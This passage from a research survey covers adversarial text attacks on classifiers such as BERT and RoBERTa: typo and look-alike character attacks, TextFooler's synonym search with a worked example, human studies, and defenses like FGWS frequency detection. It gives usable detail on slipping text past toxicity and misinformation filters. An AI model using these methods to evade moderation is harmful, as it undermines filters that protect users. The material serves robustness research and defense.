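In all these tests, the attacker could not change the first or last letter of any word, and could not alter very common words or words of fewer than four letters. These limits were meant to keep the text readable, but they are also the conditions under which ScRNN's encoding works best.

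*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack that still left each word's first and last letters unchanged but could put one typo in every word, as in "the moviie waas misreable". Across six language tasks, BERT with the recogniser averaged 78.2% accuracy on clean text and 35.3% under attack, compared with 6.6% under attack for BERT alone. The recogniser still helped, but it no longer came close to restoring the original accuracy.

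Their own defense groups words that share possible typos, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both become "aut". It replaces every word in a group, and its typos, with the group's most common member instead of trying to find the intended word. Many misspellings of a text then produce the same input, so the defender can check every distinct input that remains. Average accuracy was 76.1% on clean text and 71.3% against the worst permitted combination of typos. However, the classifier can no longer distinguish between some ordinary words.

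That guarantee covers only the permitted edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, attacked both defenses with and without the restrictions. With the restrictions in place, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, and on under 1% with the grouped words. Once the restrictions were removed, it succeeded every time against both defenses, and needed an average of only 1.28 edits against the recogniser. Lifting a single restriction, such as the one on first letters, was often enough.

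Both defenses are especially vulnerable to added or removed spaces, because they treat whatever stands between two spaces as a word. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) tested the word-grouping defense on short film reviews. With this defense, BERT's accuracy under attack was 72.6% when the attacker could edit only the inner letters of words, but 33.8% when the attacker could also split or join words.

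Abad Rocamora and colleagues think adversarial training is the more promising defense. It barely helped in the table above, where Pruthi and colleagues added successful attacks to the training data in rounds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead searched for new attacks throughout training, which reduced the success rate of one-edit attacks on BERT from 64.0% to 20.3% but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%.

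Similar training helped CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) raised CLIP's accuracy at sorting news from 44.5% to 63.3% when each text contained one adversarial character edit. That is still too low to consider the problem of misspellings solved.

### Look-alike characters and the misspellings people write

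Look-alike characters are much easier to repair, because a defender can first replace each accented or imitation letter with the plain one, without guessing from context. *Perturbations in the Wild* tested this on toxic comments. The VIPER attack, which only adds accents, succeeded every time against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but only 9% of the time once the defender had stripped the accents. Against BERT, the success rate of a version of DeepWordBug that used look-alike letters fell from 56% to 4%. The claim that such attacks are easy to stop therefore holds up well for look-alike characters.

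People who want to get a word past a filter are less predictable. The study's method, ANTHRO, collected over 600,000 human-written variants from 18 million online sentences. It groups strings that sound alike, then keeps those that differ by only a few characters. To match sounds, it uses an extended form of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. Writers capitalised part of a word ("democRATs"), hyphenated it ("de-pres-sion") or repeated letters ("diiirty").

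Machine-made misspellings mostly look different from the ones people write. The researchers used each attack to generate variants of over 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and under 0.3% of DeepWordBug's and VIPER's, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. On Reddit, they tested only five very common insults and counted a variant if at least 50 people had used it. They found 51.6% of TextBugger's variants there and 82.4% of ANTHRO's.

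ANTHRO had an advantage in this comparison because it copies what people write. The gap between the two TextBugger figures also shows that the results depend heavily on the words and the website. Still, most of TextBugger's output would be unusual in a comment section, and a defender could use that to detect it.

Human-written variants were harder to correct as well. After removing accents and look-alikes, the researchers added NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. TextBugger's average success rate fell from 81% to 66%, but ANTHRO's fell only from 81% to 74%. Such correctors are trained on common or random typos and are usually designed for misspellings only a few edits from the original, so a writer can defeat them by repeating a letter often enough. The attacker also tries many variants of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses.

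A classifier that works from sound codes instead of spellings did much better, holding ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%. But when the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits, which often change how a word sounds, the success rate on toxic comments rose to 86%.

### Flagging instead of correcting

A defender who only wants to flag suspicious texts doesn't need to find the intended word and could flag any text containing a word absent from the training set. But ordinary texts also contain such words. In Pruthi and colleagues' film reviews, 5.25% of the words in the test set never occurred in the training set. If such words were spread evenly and independently, the check would flag about 64% of ordinary 19-word reviews.

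Requiring two unseen words would cut the false positive rate to about 26%. But it would miss about 38% of the reviews with a single adversarial typo, and a single typo is enough to halve BERT's accuracy. These are rough estimates. A larger dictionary would improve these rates, though more typos would then match a word in it.

Correctors make the same mistakes less visibly. In the sentence-comparison task, the neutral-word version reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% without any attack, because it replaced correctly spelt names. Jones and colleagues measured a larger drop across their six tasks, where the recogniser reduced clean accuracy from 86.2% to 78.2%. On one of those tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 54.9%, not far above guessing.

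Slang and dialect should cause similar errors, although neither team measured them separately. Some unusual spellings also carry meaning. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier work in which word embeddings handled deliberate misspellings such as "sooorry" well. Correcting that to "sorry" removes emphasis that a sentiment classifier could have used.

### Typos that are valid words, and other writing systems

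Deleting the l from "place" gives "pace", which passes any dictionary lookup. ScRNN can still correct it, because it predicts every word from its context whether or not the input is in a dictionary, so it is partly a semantic check. For the same reason, it can also replace a correct word with a more likely one.

When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP, they excluded edits that created new English words, because such typos may change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues did the same with HotFlip. Human judges in the ANTHRO study found "gaarbage" more like something a person would write than "garage".

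In Chinese, a typing mistake usually produces a wrong but valid character, because most people type by entering a word's sound and choosing from a list of characters. ScRNN's encoding doesn't carry over to Chinese, which has no spaces between words and whose words are mostly one or two characters long, with no characters between the first and last. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes Chinese correctors as working instead from characters that sound or look alike. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) describes a benchmark called READIN that collects such input mistakes along with speech recognition errors.

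Korean falls between the two. Its letters combine into syllable blocks, and a typo may produce another valid block or leave a stray letter outside one. Lee and Lee tried a Korean grammar corrector on exam questions with typos. It repaired simple stray letters but not typos that formed valid syllables. It also rewrote one badly garbled question about accounting information as a fluent question about information in general.

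Uncorrected typos in a quarter of the syllables lowered the accuracy of current open language models on the exam by up to 10 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found the same across many languages.

Flagging typos worked better than correcting them. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate questions with typos from clean ones, and tested it on a kind of typo it had not been trained on. Its average AUC was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the model. The system could then apply extra reasoning to the flagged questions instead of rewriting them. However, the typos were random and affected at least 5% of the syllables. A single well-chosen edit would probably change the activations much less.

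## TextFooler: searching for synonyms that change a classifier's answer

TextFooler replaces the words a classifier relies on with correctly spelled words of similar meaning until the label changes. Jin and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at AAAI in 2020. They objected that misspellings make sentences look unnatural, and wanted adversarial texts that read as grammatical English and keep both the original's meaning and the label a person would give it. Substituting similar words was one of TextBugger's five kinds of edit, but it is the only kind TextFooler uses, so TextFooler needs more candidates for each word and stricter filters to discard the bad ones.

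### How the search works

TextFooler is a black-box attack. Like TextBugger, it ranks each word by how far deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If the deletion also changes the answer, from the correct label Y to another label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Here I(w) is the importance of the word w, F_Y(X) is the classifier's confidence in label Y for the text X, and X∖w is the text without w.

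Suppose deleting a word lowers "negative" from 0.97 to 0.40 and so raises "positive" from 0.03 to 0.60. The word's score is the sum of the two changes, 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14. A word whose deletion leaves the label at "negative" can score at most 0.47, so words whose deletion changes the label always rank first. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would ruin the grammar.

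It takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. Collect up to 50 words whose embeddings lie closest to that of the original word, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a sentence encoder finds the new sentence too different.
4. Query the classifier with each sentence that is left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word.

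The embeddings in the first step come from Mrkšić and colleagues, who adjusted ordinary word vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This makes TextFooler less likely to replace "worst" with "better". Morris and colleagues give the threshold for this step as 0.5, while the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. The lower threshold would admit looser synonyms.

The third step is also ambiguous. In the text, Jin and colleagues compare the candidate sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode they compare it with the current, partly altered version. Under the pseudocode's rule, each replacement could pass even if the final text differed greatly from the original.

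The review from the TextBugger example, "The script is weak and the ending is awful", shows how the steps fit together. All the numbers are again invented. The classifier labels it negative with confidence 0.97. Deleting "awful" lowers this to 0.71 and deleting "weak" to 0.80, so TextFooler starts with "awful":

| Word | Candidate | Result of the filters | Confidence in "negative" | Similarity to original |
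|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | awfully | Wrong part of speech | not queried | |
| awful | gruesome | Sentence too different | not queried | |
| awful | terrible | Passes | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| awful | horrendous | Passes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| awful | frightful | Passes | **0.74** | 0.92 |
| weak | weakness | Wrong part of speech | not queried | |
| weak | feeble | Passes | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| weak | flimsy | Passes | **0.47** | 0.88 |
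| weak | delicate | Passes | 0.38 | 0.83 |

No replacement for "awful" changes the label, so the attack keeps "frightful", which lowers the confidence most. With "frightful" in place, both "flimsy" and "delicate" bring the confidence below 0.5. TextBugger would have chosen "delicate" because it lowers the confidence more, but TextFooler chooses "flimsy" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result is "The script is flimsy and the ending is frightful", found after 1 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 16 queries.

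### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers trained on five collections of texts, using 1,000 test examples from each.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
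| Yelp reviews of businesses | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News, by topic | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News, real or fake | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

In a short film review, 16.7% comes to three or four words. The attack had to change more in news articles, about nine words out of 43, and the altered articles had an average similarity of only 0.57 to their originals. It easily made real articles look fake, but making fake ones look real, as someone spreading false stories would want to do, was much harder. This is why the fake-news classifier resisted the attack best.

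The attack's success depends mostly on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence encoder made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. In a review that called animated faces "very expressive", the full attack changed the phrase to "very affective", and the version without the encoder changed it to "very diction".

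The number of queries grows roughly linearly with the length of the text. As with TextBugger, an attacker can save queries by searching on their own model, but that works less well. Long film reviews altered to mislead one of three classifiers misled either of the others in only 10% to 25% of cases.

### Other ways to find replacement words

Several other attacks swap words similarly but find or combine the replacements differently. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) also chooses replacements greedily, but it takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It ranks words by combining each word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the classifier's confidence.

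The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts. It combines the most successful ones and mutates them again, so a replacement that looks poor early can still end up in the final text. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but Morris and colleagues traced the difference to TextFooler's looser constraints. When they gave both searches TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. The genetic search needed an average of 3,226 queries, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

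BAE and BERT-Attack get their words from a language model. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) explain in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* that BERT-Attack hides a word, has BERT predict replacements, and filters the likeliest predictions for similarity. BAE works similarly and can also insert new words. These replacements fit their context better than synonyms chosen without looking at the sentence. However, a word can fit the context perfectly and mean the opposite of the original. For example, after "the ending is", a language model may give "great" as high a probability as "awful".

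### What spelling and grammar checks find

TextFooler replaces words only with other known words, so a spelling check finds no errors in "The script is flimsy and the ending is frightful". Even the context-sensitive corrector that Li and colleagues tried on TextBugger repaired few of the edits that replaced a word with one of its neighbours in embedding space.

Morris and colleagues ran texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. For half of TextFooler's texts, LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Some of these errors are rare in human writing. Across 3,115 texts, it found an indefinite article before a plural word, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't" rose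 from 25 to 328. The part-of-speech filter misses such errors because a noun stays a noun when it changes from singular to plural.

Neither rule would make a good detector alone. Even if each of the 294 article errors fell in a different text, the article rule would flag under 10% of the adversarial texts. A defender also cannot separate the errors an attack added from the writer's own, and ordinary writers make plenty. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report that LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks.

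### Whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues' own evaluation of TextFooler was favourable. Two native English speakers judged each set of 100 altered texts, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. The altered reviews scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar"). Grammar ratings fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

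Some of the attack's output deserves those scores. One negative review described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a recurrent network's classification from negative to positive.

Jin and colleagues also list ways that replacements go wrong. Words have several senses, but the embedding gives each word only one position, so "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". Some words belong to two parts of speech, so "is biking" became "is motorcycle". Whether a replacement is acceptable also depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" hardly affects the sentiment of a review, but it changes the right answer when the task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

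Morris and colleagues thought the question put to the judges had made the attack look better than it was. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning. The researchers therefore showed judges both versions with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". An attack needed an average of 4 to pass. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, with ten judges per text and 100 texts for each combination of attack and collection.

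Their sample of altered reviews shows that the average includes both harmless changes and changes that alter the meaning. A film that was "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT changed its answer from negative to positive. That answer is arguably right for the new text, so the attack had changed the review's meaning rather than misled the classifier. In another review, TextFooler replaced "possession" with "property", although *Possession* was the title of the film. The same attack also made harmless changes, such as replacing "passable" with "presentable".

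Other studies differ on how common the bad replacements are. *AdvExpander* (2020) introduced a rival attack that adds words instead of replacing them. It reports that when three people labelled each of TextFooler's outputs in a task about pairs of questions, the majority label was correct for only 71.5% of them, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found TextFooler the best of several attacks at preserving the content of Yelp reviews, and at one setting its texts read slightly more fluently than the originals. These results are compatible because a review usually has several words that express its sentiment, while whether two questions mean the same can depend on a single word.

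### A stricter version

Morris and colleagues then tested how well the attack would work if it had to satisfy human judges. They used people's answers to set the thresholds in two stages.

In the first stage, participants saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. The researchers grouped the pairs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, in steps of 0.02, and compared the average ratings. Based on these ratings, they raised the minimum similarity to 0.9.

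In the second stage, which concerned whole passages, Morris and colleagues fixed the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. Ten people judged each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This figure applies only to the sentence encoder used in these tests, a version of BERT trained to measure similarity. TextFooler had used a different one. Morris and colleagues also added LanguageTool to the search, so that no replacement could introduce an error that the program recognises. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted (TF-adj), searches exactly as TextFooler does and differs only in what it accepts.

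| Texts | TextFooler's success rate | TF-adj's success rate | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs from image captions | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs from mixed sources | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

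Most of TextFooler's successes against BERT therefore depended on replacements that people would not accept as synonyms. Jin and colleagues reported that BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, but that drop includes many cases in which the attack changed the meaning, and some in which BERT's new answer was correct.

The stricter attack was also harder to spot. Judges asked whether a review was real or computer-altered were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler.

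### What readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks, compared with the two that Morris and colleagues tested, and used a much larger group of readers. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through a paid survey platform and the rest through universities and social networks. The attacks included TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack and a faster version of the genetic attack. They had altered film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words to mislead DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

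Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. They judged whether each one was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed. Next, participants saw four more altered reviews, were told how many words had changed, and had to find those words. Finally, they saw these four reviews beside the originals and judged whether the changes had preserved the meaning.

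Readers suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the adversarial texts (true positives) and 21.43% of the originals (false positives). Morris and colleagues had measured similar rates for TextFooler alone, with judges flagging 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones. Neither pair of rates would be good enough for a filter. If 100 of 10,000 messages were adversarial, readers with the larger study's rates would flag about 60 of those 100, along with about 2,100 ordinary messages.

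Readers found 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they suspected. That figure leaves out the 40% of adversarial texts they took for human writing, so the share they would find across all adversarial texts is probably nearer a quarter. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

The attacks differed considerably:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Altered words found in suspected texts |
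|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 45.28% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

There was no statistically significant difference in how often readers gave the original label to TextFooler's reviews and to unaltered ones. They gave BAE's texts the original label only slightly more often than chance. But an altered review can keep its sentiment without keeping its full meaning. When readers compared TextFooler's reviews with the originals, they rated the preservation of meaning at 2.47 out of 4.

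The study's design probably made the attacks look more suspicious than they usually are. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across degrees of alteration, from under 5% of the words to 40%, rather than in the proportions each attack typically produces. As a result, more than three quarters of the TextFooler texts in the first part of the study had over 20% of their words changed, whereas the average in Jin and colleagues' experiments on reviews was between 6% and 17%. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words. The faster genetic attack never changes more than 20%, which may be why it aroused the least suspicion. Participants also knew that a computer had processed some of the texts, which people reading reviews or messages normally have no reason to expect.

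### Fewer traces, fewer successes

Raising the word threshold produces cleaner text but leaves many words with only one or two acceptable synonyms, or none, so the attack is less likely to find one that changes the label. To see which constraint lowered the attack's success rate most, Morris and colleagues removed the constraints from TF-adj one at a time. The success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word threshold, and to 28.7% without the sentence threshold.

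Removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%, and the gain was below two percentage points on every other collection. Good synonyms rarely cause grammatical errors, so an attacker who uses them can satisfy a grammar checker with little extra difficulty. A defender who relies on a grammar checker would catch TextFooler's ungrammatical output, but would gain very little against an attacker who used the tighter thresholds.

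Such an attacker fails on most texts, but this matters less if they can choose what to send. A spammer with ten drafts needs only one to get through. If each draft independently had a 10.6% chance of success, as with TF-adj, at least one would succeed about two times in three.

Fluency and preserving meaning can also conflict. A replacement that suits its context is hard to notice, which helps to explain why readers found fewer of the words changed by BAE and BERT-Attack than of those changed by TextFooler or PWWS. But using a language model only to find words that fit the context does little to preserve the sentiment, and BAE often reversed it. TextFooler stays closer to the original meaning, but its replacements read awkwardly in the sentence. They also tend to be rarer than the words they replace, which a frequency-based detector can use to identify them.

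A better algorithm may not remove the difficulty. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people altered film reviews by hand, under similar rules, to change a classifier's answer. Their texts were no more natural or grammatical than those of TextFooler and three other attacks. Other readers found the original sentiment in only 58% of the human-made texts that changed the classifier's label. Few reviews seem to have a set of replacements that changes the classifier's answer without also changing a reader's judgment of the sentiment.

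For this reason, some researchers have gone back to misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character edits for their work on CLIP because word replacements often change the meaning of the text. They cite a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning.

### Results on recent classifiers

Most of these experiments used BERT or older networks, so the headline figures from the 2025 and 2026 studies are weaker evidence about current models than they seem.

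Gidatkar and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded in 93.75% of its attacks on BERT and in none of its attacks on RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a language model from Google. In the BERT test, TextFooler changed the label of 45 out of 48 short texts. BERT had already mislabelled the other 52 texts in the sample of 100, so its accuracy before the attack was 48%, no better than guessing between positive and negative.

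The zero success rates are based on even less evidence. BERT-Attack failed against RoBERTa on seven texts, but another table in the same paper gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only four texts to attack. Even seven failures in seven attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 35%, so the results do not establish that either model resists word replacement.

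A larger comparison comes from Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. It covers five tasks and three classifiers, with roughly 450 texts for each combination on average. The figures below are the success rates of BERT-Attack, which served as one of the baselines:

| Task | Recurrent network | BERT | RoBERTa with adversarial training |
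|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 98% | 96% | 67% |
| Propaganda | 80% | 70% | 32% |
| Fact-checking | 86% | 77% | 79% |
| Rumours | 79% | 44% | 41% |
| Covid-19 misinformation | 84% | 74% | 68% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on four of the five tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from adversarial training and how much from the better model. All three classifiers are small and old by the standards of 2025.

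Fazla and colleagues' own attack, BeamAttack, also takes its replacements from a language model, but it works on several partly altered texts at once and can delete words. Its success rate against RoBERTa ranged from 87% to 100%. Human raters examined a sample of its output, all from the fact-checking task and nearly all written against RoBERTa. They judged that 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. On an automatic measure, the attack's fact-checking texts against RoBERTa had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 out of 1. If the sample was typical, only about one in fourteen of the attack's counted successes was a valid adversarial text.

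*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a current commercial model that answers a question about a text by choosing an option, giving a probability or placing the text on a scale. Like TextFooler, the word-level attack greedily replaces the most important words with synonyms, but a large language model proposes the synonyms. The attack could use up to 256 queries per question. Language models, including the one that had proposed the edits, then reviewed each altered text and removed those whose correct answer had changed, which left 571 of 822.

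On these, synonym replacement changed 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. The effect is small but real, since repeating the same unaltered request changed only 0.17%. When Hu and colleagues sent the same texts to eight open models of the same type, without searching for new synonyms, between 3.2% and 10.4% of correct decisions changed.

Jev's 9.1% is within the 5.3% to 14.8% range of TF-adj's success rates against BERT in 2020. Much of the apparent progress since BERT in resisting synonym attacks may therefore come from excluding texts whose meaning changed, though the tasks and attacks differ too much for a firm comparison. Jev's figure may also be somewhat low, because Jev itself had given about two thirds of the benchmark's reference answers consistently in ten runs, and those answers are probably harder to change.

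Misspellings changed 24.1% of Jev's correct decisions, more than synonyms did. However, the misspelling attack was allowed four times as many queries, and its successful searches needed a median of 578, compared with 109 for synonyms. The eight open models received the finished texts without a new search. On those models, the two kinds of edit had much more similar effects, and misspellings changed between 6.7% and 12.7% of decisions.

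## Detection by word frequency

The words TextFooler put into the example review, "flimsy" and "frightful", are correctly spelt but much rarer in film reviews than "weak" and "awful". Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found that other synonym attacks also substitute rarer words, and used this to build a detector called FGWS (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). FGWS replaces a text's rare words with common synonyms and checks how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls.

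### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes and colleagues tested RoBERTa and two older kinds of network, one convolutional and one recurrent. They attacked 2,000 long film reviews and 1,821 short ones with the genetic attack, PWWS and two simple baselines. The "random" baseline replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet. The "prioritized" baseline also chooses the words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

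For every replacement, they counted how often the old and the new word occurred in the classifier's training data and took the natural logarithm of each count. A difference of 1 between the logarithms means that one word occurred about 2.7 times as often as the other. The table shows the averages for attacks on RoBERTa.

| Texts | Attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Substitutes found in the training data |
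|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Long film reviews | Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Long film reviews | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Short film reviews | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Short film reviews | Prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Short film reviews | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

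On long reviews, PWWS's substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced. On short reviews they were about 7 times rarer, but only about twice as rare excluding words absent from the training data. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the two groups' frequencies overlap widely (standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.5 for PWWS on long reviews), so no frequency cutoff separates substitutes from ordinary words.

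*Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the finding to TextFooler and three other attacks. Across six attacks, three classifiers and two collections of texts, 91.3% of the adversarial texts had a lower average word frequency than their originals, and 8.0% had a higher one.

### Why the substitutes are rare

One explanation is that classifiers have few examples of rare words to learn from. A classifier trained on film reviews learns that "terrible" signals a negative review because the word appears thousands of times in the training data. "Frightful" may appear only a few times, so the classifier learns little about it. Substituting a common synonym therefore rarely changes the classifier's output, and a search that keeps only successful substitutions ends up with rare words.

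Lu and colleagues made two altered versions of each long film review by randomly replacing words, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher average. A convolutional network was about as confident in the correct label on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but less confident on the lower-frequency ones. Training on rarer synonyms raised average accuracy under three attacks from 10.7% to 67.8%, close to the 68.2% reached by training on synonyms chosen with the classifier's gradients.

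The other part, that the search itself favours rare words, has weaker support. The random baseline does no searching, yet it produced the largest gap in the table. Most of the gap must therefore come from the available synonyms. The words an attack replaces are mostly common, and WordNet's synonyms for them are mostly rarer, such as "odoriferous" for "sweet".

The two baselines differ only in how they choose among the synonyms, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. Among substitutes that occur in the training data, choosing the most damaging synonym lowered the average on long reviews from 4.4 to 3.2 for the recurrent network and from 4.4 to 3.9 for the convolutional one, but made no difference for RoBERTa. This may be because RoBERTa had already been trained on a huge amount of general text, including many uses of words that are rare in film reviews, but Mozes and colleagues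 did not test this.

A detector can use the gap whatever its cause. But if the gap comes mainly from the synonym list, an attack that takes its words from elsewhere may not produce one.

### The FGWS rule

FGWS processes each text as follows:

1. Query the classifier and record its answer y and its confidence in y.
2. Find every word whose log frequency φ in the training data is below a threshold δ.
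3. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, provided that this candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Query the classifier again with the rewritten text, and flag the original if confidence in y has fallen by more than a second threshold, γ.

If X is the text received and R(X) the rewritten version, FGWS flags X when

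F_y(X) − F_y(R(X)) > γ

where F_y is the classifier's confidence in its first answer, y. The check needs only two queries, however long the text is.

To choose δ, Mozes and colleagues altered a separate set of reviews with the prioritized baseline. They tried eleven thresholds, from the lowest word frequency in the training data to the highest, and kept the one that gave the best detection. The defender therefore has to run a simple attack, but can choose δ without examples of the real one. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of the unaltered reviews in the same set.

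The table shows the rule applied to TextFooler's example review and to an ordinary review that also contains two rare words. All the numbers are invented, including δ = 3.5 (about 33 occurrences) and γ = 0.20.

| Step | Adversarial review | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Text received | The script is flimsy and the ending is frightful | The script is taut and the photography is sumptuous |
| First answer | Positive, 0.53 | Positive, 0.98 |
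| Words below δ | flimsy (2.6), frightful (2.2) | taut (2.9), sumptuous (2.5) |
| Most frequent candidates | weak (6.8), terrible (7.4) | tight (5.6), rich (6.1) |
| Confidence in "positive" after rewriting | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Fall in confidence | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Result | Flagged | Not flagged |

FGWS did not recover the original word "awful", but substituting "terrible" was enough to restore the classifier's negative answer. The ordinary review has just as many rare words, but it passes because replacing them with common synonyms does not change the classifier's answer.

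### Results

For RoBERTa, Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, a detector by Zhou and colleagues. DISP uses one BERT model to find altered words and another to reconstruct the originals. On long reviews, FGWS wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary texts and DISP wrongly flagged 9.4%. On short reviews, the rates were 11.4% and 11.9%. The last two columns give RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked texts before and after FGWS rewrote them.

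| Texts | Attack | Caught by FGWS | Caught by DISP | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Random | 83.5% | 63.6% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Long film reviews | Prioritized | 92.0% | 87.8% | 41.5% | 85.9% |
| Long film reviews | Genetic | 81.5% | 70.4% | 47.7% | 80.6% |
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 76.4% | 66.2% | 41.0% | 75.4% |
| Short film reviews | Random | 61.3% | 66.2% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
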